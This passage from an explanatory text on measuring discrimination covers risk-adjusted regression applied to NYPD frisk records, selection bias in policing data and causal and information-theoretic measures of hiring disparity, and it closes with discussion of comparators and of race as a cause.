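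The federal government has largely stopped enforcing this doctrine. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority (Executive Order 14281), and that September the EEOC told its staff to close pending complaints based on the doctrine. In December 2025 the Justice Department repealed its disparate impact rules for recipients of federal money, which include many police departments. In its June 2026 opinion, the department attacked the EEOC's guidelines.

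Employees can still sue because an executive order cannot repeal a statute. According to *Disparate Impact in AI Accountability Sources*, one stated purpose of the Civil Rights Act of 1991 is to confirm the authority for such lawsuits. Some states, including Illinois and California, have broader laws.

### Risk-adjusted regression

*Griggs* is a simple case because the Court treated the diploma as irrelevant. But Jung and colleagues acknowledge that a diploma probably predicts job performance at least slightly, as do most things an employer might record. Their method, *risk-adjusted regression*, counts each factor only to the extent that it predicts whether a decision would serve its stated aim.

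They apply it to frisks. American police may stop a pedestrian on reasonable suspicion of a crime, and may pat down the person's outer clothing if they believe the person is armed. The aim of a frisk is to protect the officer by finding weapons, and the records show whether the officer found one. The method has four steps:

1. Take the stops in which officers frisked someone. Train a model to predict, from everything recorded before the frisk, whether it would find a weapon.
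2. Use the model to estimate this probability, called risk, for everyone stopped, including people officers did not frisk.
3. Compare how often officers frisked each group, controlling for estimated risk and nothing else.
4. Test how far errors in the risk estimates could change the result.

The newer version uses a linear regression for the third step:

frisked = β_group + β_R × risk + error

Here "frisked" is 1 or 0, and the disparity between black and white people is β_black − β_white. Estimated risk is the only explanatory attribute.

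A made-up example shows how the answers can differ. Suppose officers stop 100 white people and 100 black people, and frisk everyone with a suspicious bulge or "furtive movements". Suppose also that 10% of people with a bulge carry a weapon, compared with 1% of everyone else, and that furtive movements don't change either rate.

| | Risk | White people frisked | Black people frisked |
|---|---|---|---|
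| Bulge | 10% | 40 of 40 | 20 of 20 |
| Furtive movements only | 1% | 15 of 15 | 60 of 60 |
| Neither | 1% | 0 of 45 | 0 of 20 |
| All | | 55 of 100 | 80 of 100 |

The raw disparity is 25 points. Controlling for both bulges and movements reduces it to zero, since officers treat everyone in the same row alike. But among people whose risk is 1%, officers frisk 15 of 60 white people (25%) and 60 of 80 black people (75%), a gap of 50 points. Since 70% of the people stopped are in this low-risk group, the average gap is 35 points.

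The risk-adjusted disparity is larger than the raw one because the white people stopped were more likely to be armed, which should have led officers to frisk them more often. The fully controlled disparity is zero because adjusting for furtive movements treats them as a good reason for a frisk, although they don't predict whether someone is armed.

The model in the first step can include race, because leaving out a protected attribute can make the estimates wrong. For example, women reoffend less often than men with similar criminal records, so a model that leaves out sex overestimates women's risk. Police may not treat race as grounds for suspicion, however, so Jung and colleagues repeated the analysis without it and found that the risk estimates hardly changed.

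### What the New York records show

Jung and colleagues trained their model on about a million stops from 2008 and 2009, then measured disparities in about 1.2 million stops from the next two years. Across all four years, officers frisked 44% of the white people they stopped, 57% of the black people and 58% of the Hispanic people, raw disparities of 13 and 14 percentage points. The 2019 version of the paper reports most results as odds ratios. The odds of a frisk are the number of people frisked divided by the number not frisked, and the table compares each group's odds with those of white people.

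| Controls | Black people | Hispanic people |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 1.7 | about 1.7 |
| Everything recorded before the frisk | about 1.2 | about 1.2 |
| Estimated risk | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Estimated risk and location | 2.0 | 1.6 |

If officers frisk 44% of white people, an odds ratio of 1.2 means they frisk 49% of the other group, and a ratio of 2 means 61%. The gap is therefore about 5 or about 17 percentage points, depending on the choice of controls.

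As in the made-up example, the risk-adjusted disparity is larger than the raw one. The model estimated that 2.7% of the white people stopped were carrying a weapon, compared with 1.5% of the black people and 1.7% of the Hispanic people. The disparity with full controls is much smaller, partly because those controls include records of furtive movements, which are related to race but predict weapons poorly.

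RAND's earlier *Do NYPD's Pedestrian Stop Data Indicate Racial Bias?* matched white and nonwhite pedestrians on more than 25 features of the stop, including the suspected crime, time and place. Some racial differences in frisks, searches, use of force and arrests remained, but they were considerably smaller than the raw differences. If some of those features were poor reasons for a frisk, part of that reduction came from included-variable bias.

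Jung and colleagues also tested their method on artificial stops in which the decision to frisk ignored race. That decision was poorly matched to risk, so the true risk-adjusted odds ratios were still 1.6 for black people and 1.7 for Hispanic people. Their method produced nearly the same ratios, while the regression with all the controls showed almost no disparity.

The same test shows that a risk-adjusted disparity does not prove that officers treat people differently because of race. This matters legally because the Constitution forbids intentional discrimination by the police, while the main federal disparate impact statutes cover employment and housing. In *Floyd v. City of New York* (2013), a federal court ruled the NYPD's stop-and-frisk practices unconstitutional, as ISLG's *An Examination of NYPD Stop and Frisk Practices* (2025) recounts. The plaintiffs presented evidence similar to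 the fully controlled figures. The risk-adjusted figures are better evidence that the frisks imposed an unjustified burden than that officers intended to discriminate.

### Why not simply compare how often frisks succeed?

The economist Gary Becker proposed a simpler method, the outcome test, which compares how often decisions succeed across groups. If officers find weapons on a smaller share of the black people they stop than of others, they may be stopping black people on weaker evidence. The estimates of 2.7% and 1.5% suggest that they are.

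But comparing average outcomes can also mislead. Jung and colleagues describe a bank that lends to anyone with at least a 90% chance of repaying. If its creditworthy white applicants all have a 95% chance and its creditworthy black applicants a 99% chance, black borrowers will repay more often. The outcome test would suggest that the bank holds black applicants to a higher standard, although it applies the same threshold to everyone. Comparing people with the same risk avoids this problem, which researchers call infra-marginality.

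Even then, the result can depend on how an analyst averages over risk levels. Officers frisked black and Hispanic people more often than white people at every risk level, so any average would show a disparity. But they frisked low-risk Hispanic people more often than low-risk black people, and the reverse was true at high risk. An analyst comparing these two groups could therefore find a disparity against either one, depending on which risk levels were given more weight.

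### What risk leaves out

Risk-adjusted regression requires a measurable aim. Frisks suit it unusually well because the law allows them only for safety, but finding a weapon is still a rough measure of danger. In *Precinct or Prejudice*, Goel, Rao and Shroff (2016) note that the weapons found were typically knives and only about 10% were guns. If one group's weapons were more often guns, people with the same estimated risk of carrying a weapon would not be equally dangerous.

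Police might also argue that frisking low-risk people deters crime in violent neighbourhoods, which could justify different standards in different places. Jung and colleagues allowed for this by adding the police precinct and the type of location, such as public housing, to the controls. The Hispanic disparity fell from 1.9 to 1.6 and the black disparity hardly changed. They warn that adding such controls can bring back included-variable bias, because location is related to race and only partly to any legitimate aim.

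The method is harder to apply to promotions, where employers disagree about what counts as good performance and often measure it by supervisors' ratings. A model trained on biased ratings would reproduce their bias.

Crime data can have the same fault. Suppose 20% of black defendants and 20% of white defendants commit a new offence after release from jail, but police catch three quarters of the black offenders and half of the white ones. A model trained on arrests would put the risk at 15% for black defendants and 10% for white ones. A judge who detained more black defendants would appear to be responding to risk. Records of whether a frisk found a weapon are less prone to this distortion than arrest records, though they still depend on how carefully the officer searched.

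Errors in the risk model can also distort the measured disparity. A similar model, built for *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (2024) from NYPD stops between 2008 and 2013, slightly overestimated how likely white people were to be armed. This kind of error would exaggerate the risk-adjusted disparity, because the adjustment would compare white people with black people who were somewhat more likely to be armed. Jung and colleagues found that their own model's predictions closely matched the rate at which frisks found weapons in each racial group.

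### How much could unrecorded factors change the result?

Officers also see things they don't write down. An evasive answer might legitimately prompt a frisk, and if one group gave such answers more often, the risk estimates would leave out part of the reason for the disparity.

In 2019 Jung and colleagues tested this by assuming a hidden yes-or-no factor that could triple both the odds of a frisk and the odds that a frisk would find a weapon. They allowed the factor to be arbitrarily common or rare in each racial group, and calculated the largest and smallest disparities that could result. Black and Hispanic people were still more likely to be frisked than white people who were equally likely to be carrying a weapon.

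To judge whether a tripling was large enough, the researchers deleted 20 variables describing why the officer had stopped the person from their artificial stops. The true disparities stayed well within the range they had calculated. This supports the choice of a tripling, although a real hidden factor could be stronger than any recorded on the form.

The newer version replaces the hidden factor with a single number, the average error in the risk estimates. A simulation with severe gaps in the data corresponds to an average error of 0.7 percentage points, which is large when the average risk is 1.7%. Jung and colleagues then split the city's 76 precincts into three groups by the racial mix of the people stopped and found similar disparities in each. But in the precincts where at least 97% of those stopped were not white, an error of 0.7 points could reverse the disparity, so the evidence there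 is much weaker than for the city as a whole.

### Records that exist only because someone was stopped

All of these figures cover only people officers had already stopped. If officers discriminate in choosing whom to stop, the kinds of people in the records will differ between groups. Knox, Lowe and Mummolo argued in 2020 that this can make discrimination in the use of force look much smaller than it is.

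In *Can Racial Bias in Policing Be Credibly Estimated*, Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020) divide encounters between police and civilians into four types, by whether the officer would stop the person regardless of race, only if the person belonged to a minority, only if the person were white, or not at all. They give assault as the example of the first type and jaywalking as the example of the second.

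Suppose officers encounter 200 white and 200 minority civilians, and half of each group have committed assault and half have jaywalked. (The numbers are invented.)

| | White civilians | Minority civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Stops for assault | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Force in those stops | 40 | 50 |
| Stops for jaywalking | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Force in those stops | 0 | 10 |
| Force per recorded stop | 40% | 30% |
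| Force per encounter | 20% | 30% |

Officers use more force against minority civilians, yet the stop records suggest the opposite. The records include many stops of minority civilians for jaywalking, which seldom turn violent and so lower the share of minority stops that involve force. The share for white civilians isn't lowered in the same way, because officers didn't stop white jaywalkers and the records leave them out.

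Knox and colleagues were replying to Gaebler, Cai and others, three of whom also worked on risk-adjusted regression. Gaebler and his co-authors had written that "concerns about post-treatment bias may be misplaced". Their argument rests on a condition they call *subset ignorability*:

Y(d) is independent of D, given X and M = 1

D is the person's race, X is everything in the record, and M = 1 means the officer made the stop. Y(d) is whether the officer would use force if the person's race were d. The condition requires that, among stopped people with matching records, officers would be equally likely to use force against each racial group if everyone were of the same race. It does not require the stops themselves to be fair.

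In the example, the condition fails if the records do not distinguish assault from jaywalking. If they do, an analyst can compare the assault stops alone and will correctly find that officers used force in 50% of stops of minority civilians and 40% of stops of white civilians. The analyst still could not compare the treatment of jaywalkers by race, because officers stopped no white jaywalkers, and would miss the ten uses of force that resulted from discriminatory stops.

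Knox and colleagues object that records never fully separate the types, because an officer's suspicion or mood can affect both the stop and the use of force without appearing on any form. They prove that even if chance alone determined the race of the person in each encounter, and officers never stopped someone only for being white, the condition would hold only if officers were equally ready to use force in both remaining types. They consider equal readiness implausible for assault and jaywalking. If the racial groups also differ in unrecorded ways before the stop, the condition holds only if omitted-variable bias exactly cancels the bias from selective stops.

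That objection is strongest when the records are incomplete. If they contain everything that influenced the second decision, people with matching records are comparable, and the analysis does not depend on a lucky cancellation. The records come close to this when a prosecutor decides on charges from a written file, provided that the analyst can read the same file and that the police wrote it fairly. They fall well short when an officer stops someone and uses force a minute later, so Knox and colleagues have the better argument about force.

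### Correcting for the missing encounters

Knox and colleagues calculate how the missing encounters could change the comparison, instead of assuming that the biases disappear. They assume that officers never use force without recording a stop, that officers never stop someone only for being white, and that every encounter in a given place and time is equally likely to involve someone from a minority. Under these assumptions, the only encounters missing from the comparison are those in which officers did not stop a white person but would have stopped that person if they had belonged to a minority, and none of these involved force.

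The analyst must assume how many such encounters there were. Suppose half of the minority stops would not have happened to white people. Then 100 white encounters are missing in addition to the 100 recorded stops, and police used force in 40 of the 200, or 20%, compared with 30% for minorities. If only a quarter of the minority stops would not have happened to white people, about 33 white encounters would be missing. The white rate would then be 40 out of 133, or 30%, and there would be no disparity. The result therefore depends heavily on a number that can't be calculated from the stop records.

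*Sequential Sensitivity Analysis for Multiple Assumptions* (Leavitt, Bowers and Miratrix, 2026) also relaxes the assumption about whom officers encounter. Two officers on the same beat may walk different streets. If the officer who spends more time on blocks with many minority residents is also quicker to use force against people of any race, minorities will experience more force even though neither officer treats people differently by race.

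The number Γ (gamma) measures the possible imbalance. It is the largest factor by which the odds of meeting a minority civilian can differ between two encounters in the same context. At Γ = 1, the odds are equal. At Γ = 1.5, if one encounter has a 50% chance of being with a minority civilian, another could have anywhere from a 40% to a 60% chance.

Leavitt and colleagues applied this to NYPD stops from 2003 to 2013 and found strong evidence of a substantial racial disparity in force at plausible levels of discrimination in stops. But small departures from Γ = 1 undermined the conclusion that discrimination in the use of force caused the disparity. Census data showed that most patrol areas were mixed enough to allow such departures, though the researchers do not claim that officers actually patrol in a way that produces them.

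These objections affect risk-adjusted regression less directly, because it compares frisks among people already stopped and does not try to estimate the causal effect of race. But it still leaves out the harm of the stop itself, so a black pedestrian whom officers stop for no good reason and do not frisk counts in the data as someone they treated leniently.

### Stops that officers did not report

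Records can also be incomplete because officers fail to report some stops. The court in *Floyd* appointed a monitor to oversee reforms, and the NYPD Monitor's *13th Report and Submission Letter* (2023) found that after the court's order, frisk rates in recorded stops did not differ significantly between racial groups. When the analysts adjusted for undocumented stops, frisk rates between 2016 and 2019 were 8 to 14 percentage points higher for black people, and 5 to 7 points higher for Hispanic people, than for white people and others. The lack of a significant difference in recorded stops may therefore be due to unreported stops.

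The same doubt applies to the fall in stops. According to the NYPD Monitor's *Twentieth Report* (2024), the number of black and Hispanic people the police reported stopping fell by more than 90% between 2013 and 2022, while their share of all reported stops stayed much the same. Underreporting alone is very unlikely to explain a fall that large, but the figures don't show how many stops went unreported.

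New York has since begun to record less serious encounters under the How Many Stops Act. In the first year, officers classed 98% of encounters as Level 1, the lowest, according to TMI's *Analyzing the first year of NYC police encounter data*. TMI is the research arm of the Legal Defense Fund, which supported the law. The analysis found that police were significantly more likely to approach black people than white people at every level.

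These records could help researchers estimate how many white people the police speak to but do not stop, which the older data could not show. They still omit everyone the police saw and ignored. *Causal inference and racial bias in policing* (2024) argues for using mobility data, which record where people travel and could show who was on the same streets as the police.

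## Hiring with a genuine job requirement: causal measures

Fire services may require applicants to lift a given weight, because firefighters sometimes have to carry people out of burning buildings. The test will probably reject more women than men. *An Information-Theoretic Quantification of Discrimination with Exempt Features* (Dutta, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2020) gives it as an example of a requirement that employers may use despite this effect. An analyst who suspects discrimination in the rest of the selection process could compare men and women with the same lifting result. But that comparison uses only records of what happened, and the complaint is about what would have happened if an applicant had been of the other sex. Causal measures are meant to estimate this by adding assumptions about the process that produced the records.

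In *Fairness Under Feature Exemptions*, Dutta, Venkatesh and colleagues develop the idea with the example of a company hiring software engineers for safety-critical work. They call its coding test a critical feature, another name for an explanatory attribute. The company may also use other information, such as aptitude tests and reference letters, as long as this adds no disparity of its own. If 60% of applicants pass the coding test but the company can interview only 10%, for example, it needs other information to choose whom to invite. Disparity that the coding test accounts for is *exempt*, and all other disparity is *non-exempt*. Dutta and colleagues assume that the critical features are known, and say that choosing them takes lawyers and social scientists.

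### Two failures of conditional mutual information

Conditional statistical parity is a yes-or-no requirement. One way to measure how far a company departs from it is conditional mutual information:

I(Z; Ŷ | X) = Σ P(x) × Σ P(z, ŷ | x) × log₂ [ P(z, ŷ | x) / (P(z | x) × P(ŷ | x)) ]

Z is the protected attribute, Ŷ is the decision and X is the critical feature. The measure is the mutual information that FairTest used for the Staples prices, calculated within each stratum and then averaged. With base-2 logarithms, it is in bits. It is zero exactly when conditional statistical parity holds. If half the people in every stratum are women, it reaches its maximum of one bit when the decision reveals everyone's sex.

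The measure can fail to detect an effect of sex or indicate one that doesn't exist. Let Z be 1 for women and 0 for men, and let U be 1 for people who code well and 0 otherwise. Half of the applicants are women, and half of each sex code well. "Z xor U" equals 1 when exactly one of Z and U is 1.

Suppose a company shows a job advert only to men who code well and women who code badly, so Ŷ = Z xor U, where Z is sex, U is coding skill and Ŷ is whether a person sees the advert. Half of the men and half of the women see it, so the raw measure I(Z; Ŷ) is zero, even though changing anyone's sex would change whether they see it. Conditioning on coding skill reveals this dependence. Among good coders, every man and no woman sees the advert, and I(Z; Ŷ | U) is one bit. But if the job does not require coding and no feature counts as critical, there is nothing to condition on, and the measure stays at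 zero.

Now suppose the company ignores the coding test, judges applicants by samples of their code, and hires everyone who codes well, so Ŷ = U and sex has no effect on who gets a job. The test is accurate for men, but it fails women who code well and passes women who don't, so X = Z xor U. Among applicants who passed the test, the company hires all of the men and none of the women, and among those who failed, it does the reverse. I(Z; Ŷ | X) is therefore one bit, the largest possible value, although the company has treated everyone fairly.

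A test that reverses women's results is far-fetched, but a milder fault can also distort the measure. Suppose good coders get one point and men get an extra, unearned point. Women who code well and men who code badly then both score 1. The company hires all of those women and none of those men, so it looks biased against men when people with equal scores are compared. The measure is half a bit. The same collider bias made women look favoured in the made-up company with unfair promotions.

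### The impossibility theorem

Dutta and colleagues list six properties that a measure of non-exempt disparity should have:

1. It is zero if changing the protected attribute would never change the decision.
2. It is above zero if the decision contains information about the protected attribute that the critical features do not.
3. It is above zero in cases like the job advert, where a second factor hides the effect of sex. It is zero if all of the effect passes through the critical features and no hidden factor affects both them and the decision by separate routes.
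4. It equals the total disparity if no feature is critical.
5. It never rises when more features become critical.
6. It is zero if every feature is critical.

Dutta and colleagues prove that no measure calculated from observed data alone can have all six. The proof needs only two made-up companies with identical records. With 1,000 applicants, the records would look like this:

| Sex | Coding test | Hired | Applicants |
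|---|---|---|---|
| Man | Pass | Yes | 250 |
| Man | Fail | No | 250 |
| Woman | Pass | No | 250 |
| Woman | Fail | Yes | 250 |

At one company, the test reverses women's results, and the company corrects for this, so it hires everyone who codes well. Sex has no effect on the outcome, so the first property requires the measure to be zero. At the other company, the test is accurate, and the company hires men who code well and women who code badly. The third property requires the measure to be above zero. But both companies produce the same table, so any formula applied to it gives the same number for both.

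Even the software's source code would not distinguish the two companies, because both hire the men who pass the test and the women who fail it. They differ in what the test measures, which an investigator could find out by giving a programming task to some of the women who failed. The example also shows that zero disparity, as the researchers define it, is not a legal standard. The company that corrects for its faulty test does so by using each applicant's sex, and the US Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to adjust test scores by sex or race.

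### Visible and masked disparity

To satisfy all six properties, Dutta and colleagues use a causal model in which each feature depends on the protected attribute and on hidden factors, such as natural ability, that are unrelated to it. Write U for all the hidden factors. The total disparity is

I(Z; (Ŷ, U)) = I(Z; Ŷ | U)

This is how much someone could learn about applicants' sex from the decision if they already knew everything about the applicants that sex did not cause. It is zero exactly when changing a person's sex would never change the decision. The part that appears in the raw figures, I(Z; Ŷ), is called *visible*, and the rest, which other factors hide, is called *masked*.

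The researchers then split both parts into exempt and non-exempt disparity. Visible disparity is exempt if the information about sex in the decision is also in the critical features. It is non-exempt if the information is unique to the decision. Unique information is the smallest conditional mutual information that is possible if sex keeps its actual relationship with the decision and its actual relationship with the critical features. For all non-exempt disparity, masked or visible, their formula is

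min Unique( (Z, Uₐ) : (Ŷ, U_b) | X )

The minimum is taken over every way of dividing the hidden factors into two groups, Uₐ and U_b. Roughly, Uₐ is for factors that affect the decision only through the critical features, if at all, and U_b is for the rest. Subtracting the visible non-exempt part leaves the masked non-exempt part.

The table applies these definitions to five versions of the company, with results in bits. In each version, the critical feature is either coding skill or the coding test. A "biased" test gives men one extra point.

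| What the company does | Total | Exempt, visible | Exempt, masked | Non-exempt, visible | Non-exempt, masked | Conditional mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks people by a biased coding test | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Adds up a fair coding test and a biased aptitude test | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.5 |
| Shows an advert to men who code well and women who code badly | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
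| Subtracts true skill from a biased coding score | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Ignores a biased coding test and hires on true skill | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

Conditional mutual information is 0.5 bits in three rows, but the non-exempt disparity in those rows is 1, 0.5 and 0. In the first row, a score of 1 could belong to a woman who codes well or a man who codes badly, so differences in skill mask half the effect of sex.

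Results in bits are hard to use in a dispute because they don't show whether men or women are disadvantaged and can't be converted into jobs or money. Dutta and colleagues acknowledge that other formulas could satisfy the same six properties and give different numbers.

Whether masking is harmful is partly a moral judgement. In the 2020 paper, a company shows an advert for expensive housing to white people with high incomes and black people with low incomes. If its software tossed a coin instead of checking incomes, the formula would still be Z xor U, with U now representing the coin toss, but everyone would have the same 50% chance of seeing the advert. Dutta and colleagues say that this could even prevent discrimination. Their 2020 measure, which had to satisfy only four properties, therefore ignores masks that do not come from critical features, whereas the later measure counts them.

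Nobody knows the hidden factors behind real hiring decisions, so the researchers calculated the full split only for simulated data. For the Adult census data, with working hours as the critical feature, they trained neural networks to predict high incomes and penalised different measures of disparity by sex. Accuracy was 85.1% with no penalty, 84.9% when they penalised unique information, 84.3% for conditional mutual information and 83.7% for raw mutual information. The equally weighted penalties removed different amounts of disparity, so the figures do not show which measure reaches a given level of fairness with the least loss of accuracy.

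### Resolving variables and path-specific effects

A simpler approach uses only a diagram of causes. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus et al., 2017) calls a variable *resolving* if the protected attribute affects it in a way that people accept as non-discriminatory. A decision shows unresolved discrimination if some chain of arrows runs from the protected attribute to the decision without passing through a resolving variable.

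```
sex  --->  coding test    --->  hiring
sex  --->  aptitude test  --->  hiring
```

If the coding test is a resolving variable and the aptitude test is not, the chain through the aptitude test is unresolved discrimination. At Berkeley, if department is treated as resolving, the effect of sex through applicants' choice of department would not count as discrimination, but a direct arrow from sex to admission still would.

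The diagram shows whether such a chain exists but not how much it affects the decision. A *path-specific effect* measures this by changing the protected attribute along some arrows and not others. For a female applicant, an analyst would estimate what her aptitude score would have been if she were a man, keep her coding score the same, and see whether the decision changes.

Dutta and colleagues object that this can exempt too much. In the fourth row of the table, the company subtracts true skill from the coding score, which leaves only the men's extra point, so sex alone decides who gets hired. But because sex affects the decision only through the coding test, a path-specific measure would exempt the whole disparity. The split in the table counts half of it as non-exempt. A court could be stricter without using either measure, because a company that uses a coding test to find out who is male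 is not using it as a job requirement.

### Direct, indirect and spurious effects

Zhang and Bareinboim (2017), in *Fairness in Decision-Making*, sort the paths between the protected attribute and the outcome into three kinds. A direct effect passes through no other recorded variable. An indirect effect passes through mediators. A spurious effect comes from confounders. If w stands for mediators, c for confounders, m for men and f for women, the effects of moving from women to men are

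direct = Σ [P(y | m, w, c) − P(y | f, w, c)] × P(w | f, c) × P(c | f)

indirect = Σ P(y | f, w, c) × [P(w | m, c) − P(w | f, c)] × P(c | f)

spurious = Σ P(y | f, w, c) × P(w | f, c) × [P(c | m) − P(c | f)]

Suppose 60% of the men and 40% of the women who apply for a job hold a relevant qualification, and there are no confounders. The company hires 50% of qualified men, 40% of qualified women and 10% of everyone else. It hires 34% of the men and 22% of the women overall, a gap of 12 points. If it treated women as it treats men, it would hire 26% of them, so the direct effect is 4 points. If women were as likely as men to be qualified but the company still treated them as women, it would hire 28% of them, so the indirect effect is 6 points.

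These add up to only 10 points because a qualification helps men more than women. To make the sum exact, Zhang and Bareinboim measure one of the effects with men as the baseline. At the men's hiring rates, the difference in qualifications accounts for 8 points, and 4 + 8 = 12. Measuring the direct effect at the men's qualifications instead gives 6 + 6. The same choice arose with the two pay scales in the Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition. *Causal Fairness Analysis* averages the two answers, which gives a direct effect of 5 points and an indirect effect of 7.

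A raw disparity of zero can hide large effects. In one of Zhang and Bareinboim's simulations, changing only the protected attribute lowered the probability of the outcome by about 81 percentage points, and changing only the mediators lowered it by about 80. Changing both altered it by less than one point.

In another example, a company hires only highly educated people. Education in this imaginary society makes people less religious, so the company hires fewer believers, and a believer sues. The direct and indirect effects of religion on hiring are zero, and the whole disparity is spurious. Whether the disparity is acceptable depends on whether the job needs highly educated people.

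*Causal Fairness Analysis* handles such judgements using the legal defence of business necessity. An analyst lists the variables the defence covers, and a protected trait such as sex must have no effect through any others. In the paper's example, a company introduces software to set salaries, and a group of men sues because their pay has fallen. The court forbids any direct effect of sex but allows an indirect effect through job qualifications. It also requires the indirect effect to stay the same size as under the old salaries, so that the company can't suddenly give more weight to qualifications that men tend to hold. But if the old salaries already gave those qualifications too much weight, the court's rule would preserve the error.

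### What the method found in census data

*Causal Fairness Analysis* also applies the method to 2018 US census data on government employees. Men earned an average of $14,000 a year more than women. The analysis treats age, race and nationality as confounders, and family status, education and information about people's work as mediators. The estimated direct effect of sex was $9,980 (95% confidence interval ± $1,049), or about 71% of the gap.

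The paper's procedure treats a nonzero direct effect as evidence of disparate treatment. That inference is too strong for these data because many different employers set the salaries. The direct effect also includes any effect that passes through variables missing from the records, as does the unexplained part of a pay gap.

A court might accept some mediators, such as education, as reasons for higher pay but reject others, such as marital status. In its simplest form, the method requires an analyst to accept or reject all the mediators together. Judging them separately requires a more detailed causal diagram.

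The measures in this section differ greatly in how much an analyst has to know.

| Measure | What the analyst must know or assume |
|---|---|
| Conditional mutual information | Only the recorded data |
| Resolving variables | A causal diagram that includes every relevant path |
| Direct, indirect and spurious effects | Which variables are confounders and which are mediators, and that no unrecorded factor affects two of the protected attribute, the mediators and the outcome |
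| Exempt and non-exempt disparity, visible and masked | How every feature depends on the protected attribute and on hidden factors |

The assumptions about unrecorded factors are hard to defend for hiring. Ambition, for instance, could affect both which qualifications people obtain and how well they do in interviews. Zhang and Bareinboim show that some of these effects can be estimated despite unrecorded common causes, but only with data from a special kind of experiment.

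### Choosing the comparator

These causal measures all imagine changing a person's sex or race while keeping something else about the person the same. *Mutatis Mutandis* (Alvarez and Ruggieri, 2024) discusses what should stay the same. A discrimination claim compares the complainant with a *comparator*, a real or imagined person outside the protected group. In the paper's example, a university awards tenure based on publications alone. It refuses tenure to Clara and Mike, who each have 12 papers, and grants it to Vincent, who has 18. Clara is a mother, and research has found that parenthood slows women's academic careers more than men's. If Clara would have published six more papers had she not become a mother, should the university compare her with Mike or with Vincent?

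Mike is the *ceteris paribus* comparator ("all else being equal"), who differs from Clara only in sex. Vincent is the *mutatis mutandis* comparator ("with the appropriate adjustments"), who also differs in whatever followed from her sex. Ordinary situation testing looks for people like Mike, and Alvarez and Ruggieri's counterfactual version looks for people like Vincent. In symbols, the ordinary method requires

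d(x, x′) ≤ ε

Here x stands for Clara's attributes, x′ for the man's, d for how different they are, and ε for the largest difference allowed. The adjusted method replaces x with a causal model's estimate, g:

d(g(x, woman), x′) ≤ ε

Alvarez and Ruggieri tested both comparators on the records of 21,790 law school applicants. They simulated the admission decisions by applying a single cutoff to a weighted sum of each applicant's grades and admission test score. Each comparison used 100 people from each group.

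| Cases flagged as possible discrimination | Ordinary comparator | Adjusted comparator |
|---|---|---|
| Non-white applicants | 64 (1.8%) | 400 (11.4%) |
| Women | 258 (2.7%) | 296 (3.1%) |

The cutoff was the same for everyone, so a comparison of people with exactly equal grades and scores would have flagged nobody. The ordinary method flagged some cases because its matches were approximate. The adjusted method flagged many more non-white applicants because its causal model predicted that they would have had higher grades and scores if they had been white. These cases are evidence of inequality before the application if the model is right, but they are not evidence that a law school treated applicants differently by race.

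Alvarez and Ruggieri consider the ordinary comparator useful for uncovering direct discrimination, and do not say that the adjusted one is always better. They argue for adjusting because European law aims at substantive equality, which means changing the conditions that hold a group back as well as treating similar people alike. In Clara's case, much depends on the six papers. A model can estimate the average effect of motherhood, but nobody can observe how many papers Clara would have written as a man.

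### Can anyone change only a person's race?

The legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann has a deeper objection to the ordinary comparator. She argues that a black applicant has no white double who is identical in every other way, because race is a social category and racial categories "fundamentally structure the interpretation and relevance of other characteristics" (quoted in Alvarez and Ruggieri). For example, a degree from Howard University, a historically black institution, does not mean the same thing on a white applicant's résumé as on a black applicant's.

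*Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) sets out the technical form of this objection, which Kohler-Hausmann developed with Lily Hu. In a causal model, an analyst must be able to change one variable without automatically changing another. If names, schools and neighbourhoods are part of what makes up a person's race, an analyst cannot change race while holding them fixed. Race and its components then cannot appear in the same model, and the effect of race "alone" has no clear meaning.

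Defenders of causal models have offered several replies:

- Greiner and Rubin propose to study the effect of perceived race, which an experimenter can change by putting a different name on an application. Mossé and colleagues respond that perceptions of race are just as bound up with perceptions of names and schools.
- Sen and Wasow treat race as a bundle of components and would call it discrimination if any one of them caused worse treatment.
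- Weinberger treats names as signals of race and not as part of it, so that an experimenter can vary the signal separately. Mossé and colleagues think that this takes too narrow a view of race, since schools and social position would have to be mere signals as well.
- Alvarez and Ruggieri agree that the ordinary comparator leaves out much of what race does, but they complain that Kohler-Hausmann offers no other way to test a claim. They present their adjusted comparator as a response to her.

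The adjusted comparator addresses only part of her objection. Its grades and test scores can change with race, but the comparison still assumes that race is a separate cause of them, which she disputes.

Mossé and colleagues propose to describe race at two levels, because race can be a summary of detailed attributes such as ancestry, appearance and schooling. They use the analogy of a bird that pecks at anything red. An experimenter cannot change an object from red to blue without also changing its exact shade, say from crimson to cyan, but redness still causes the pecking because every shade of red has the same effect. Similarly, changing race means changing some of the attributes it summarizes. Race and its components go into separate models, so neither model requires changing one while holding the other fixed.

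The analogy works only if different ways of changing race have roughly the same effect. Mossé and colleagues acknowledge that the effects may differ. Changing "Greg" to "Jamal" on a résumé could affect employers differently from changing "Harvard" to "Howard". They regard this as largely a question for experiments, so they show that causal models of race are possible but not that any particular one is accurate.

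They also accept that facts alone do not determine which attributes should change along with race or sex. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the US Supreme Court considered a man fired for being attracted to men. The majority compared him with a woman attracted to men, whom the employer would have kept, and found sex discrimination. The dissenting judges compared him with a woman attracted to women, whom the employer would also have fired. Both sides changed the employee's sex but disagreed about what to hold fixed.

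Holding everything else fixed can also produce an absurd comparison. Mossé and colleagues imagine an experiment in which a man and a woman with matching résumés both wear make-up and a skirt to job interviews. Employers may well prefer the woman, but this would reveal little about how they treat men and women who dress in the usual way.

The same problem affects the experiment in which Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers résumés under different names. White-sounding names brought 50% more calls for interview than black-sounding ones. The résumés were otherwise alike, but a résumé typical of people called Greg may be unusual for people called Jamal. Mossé and colleagues argue that the comparison still matters if one believes that people with equal records deserve equal chances. But even if such an experiment found no difference, employers could still be rejecting people because they attended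 a historically black university.

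## Job advertisements, job matching and language models: audits that compare like with like

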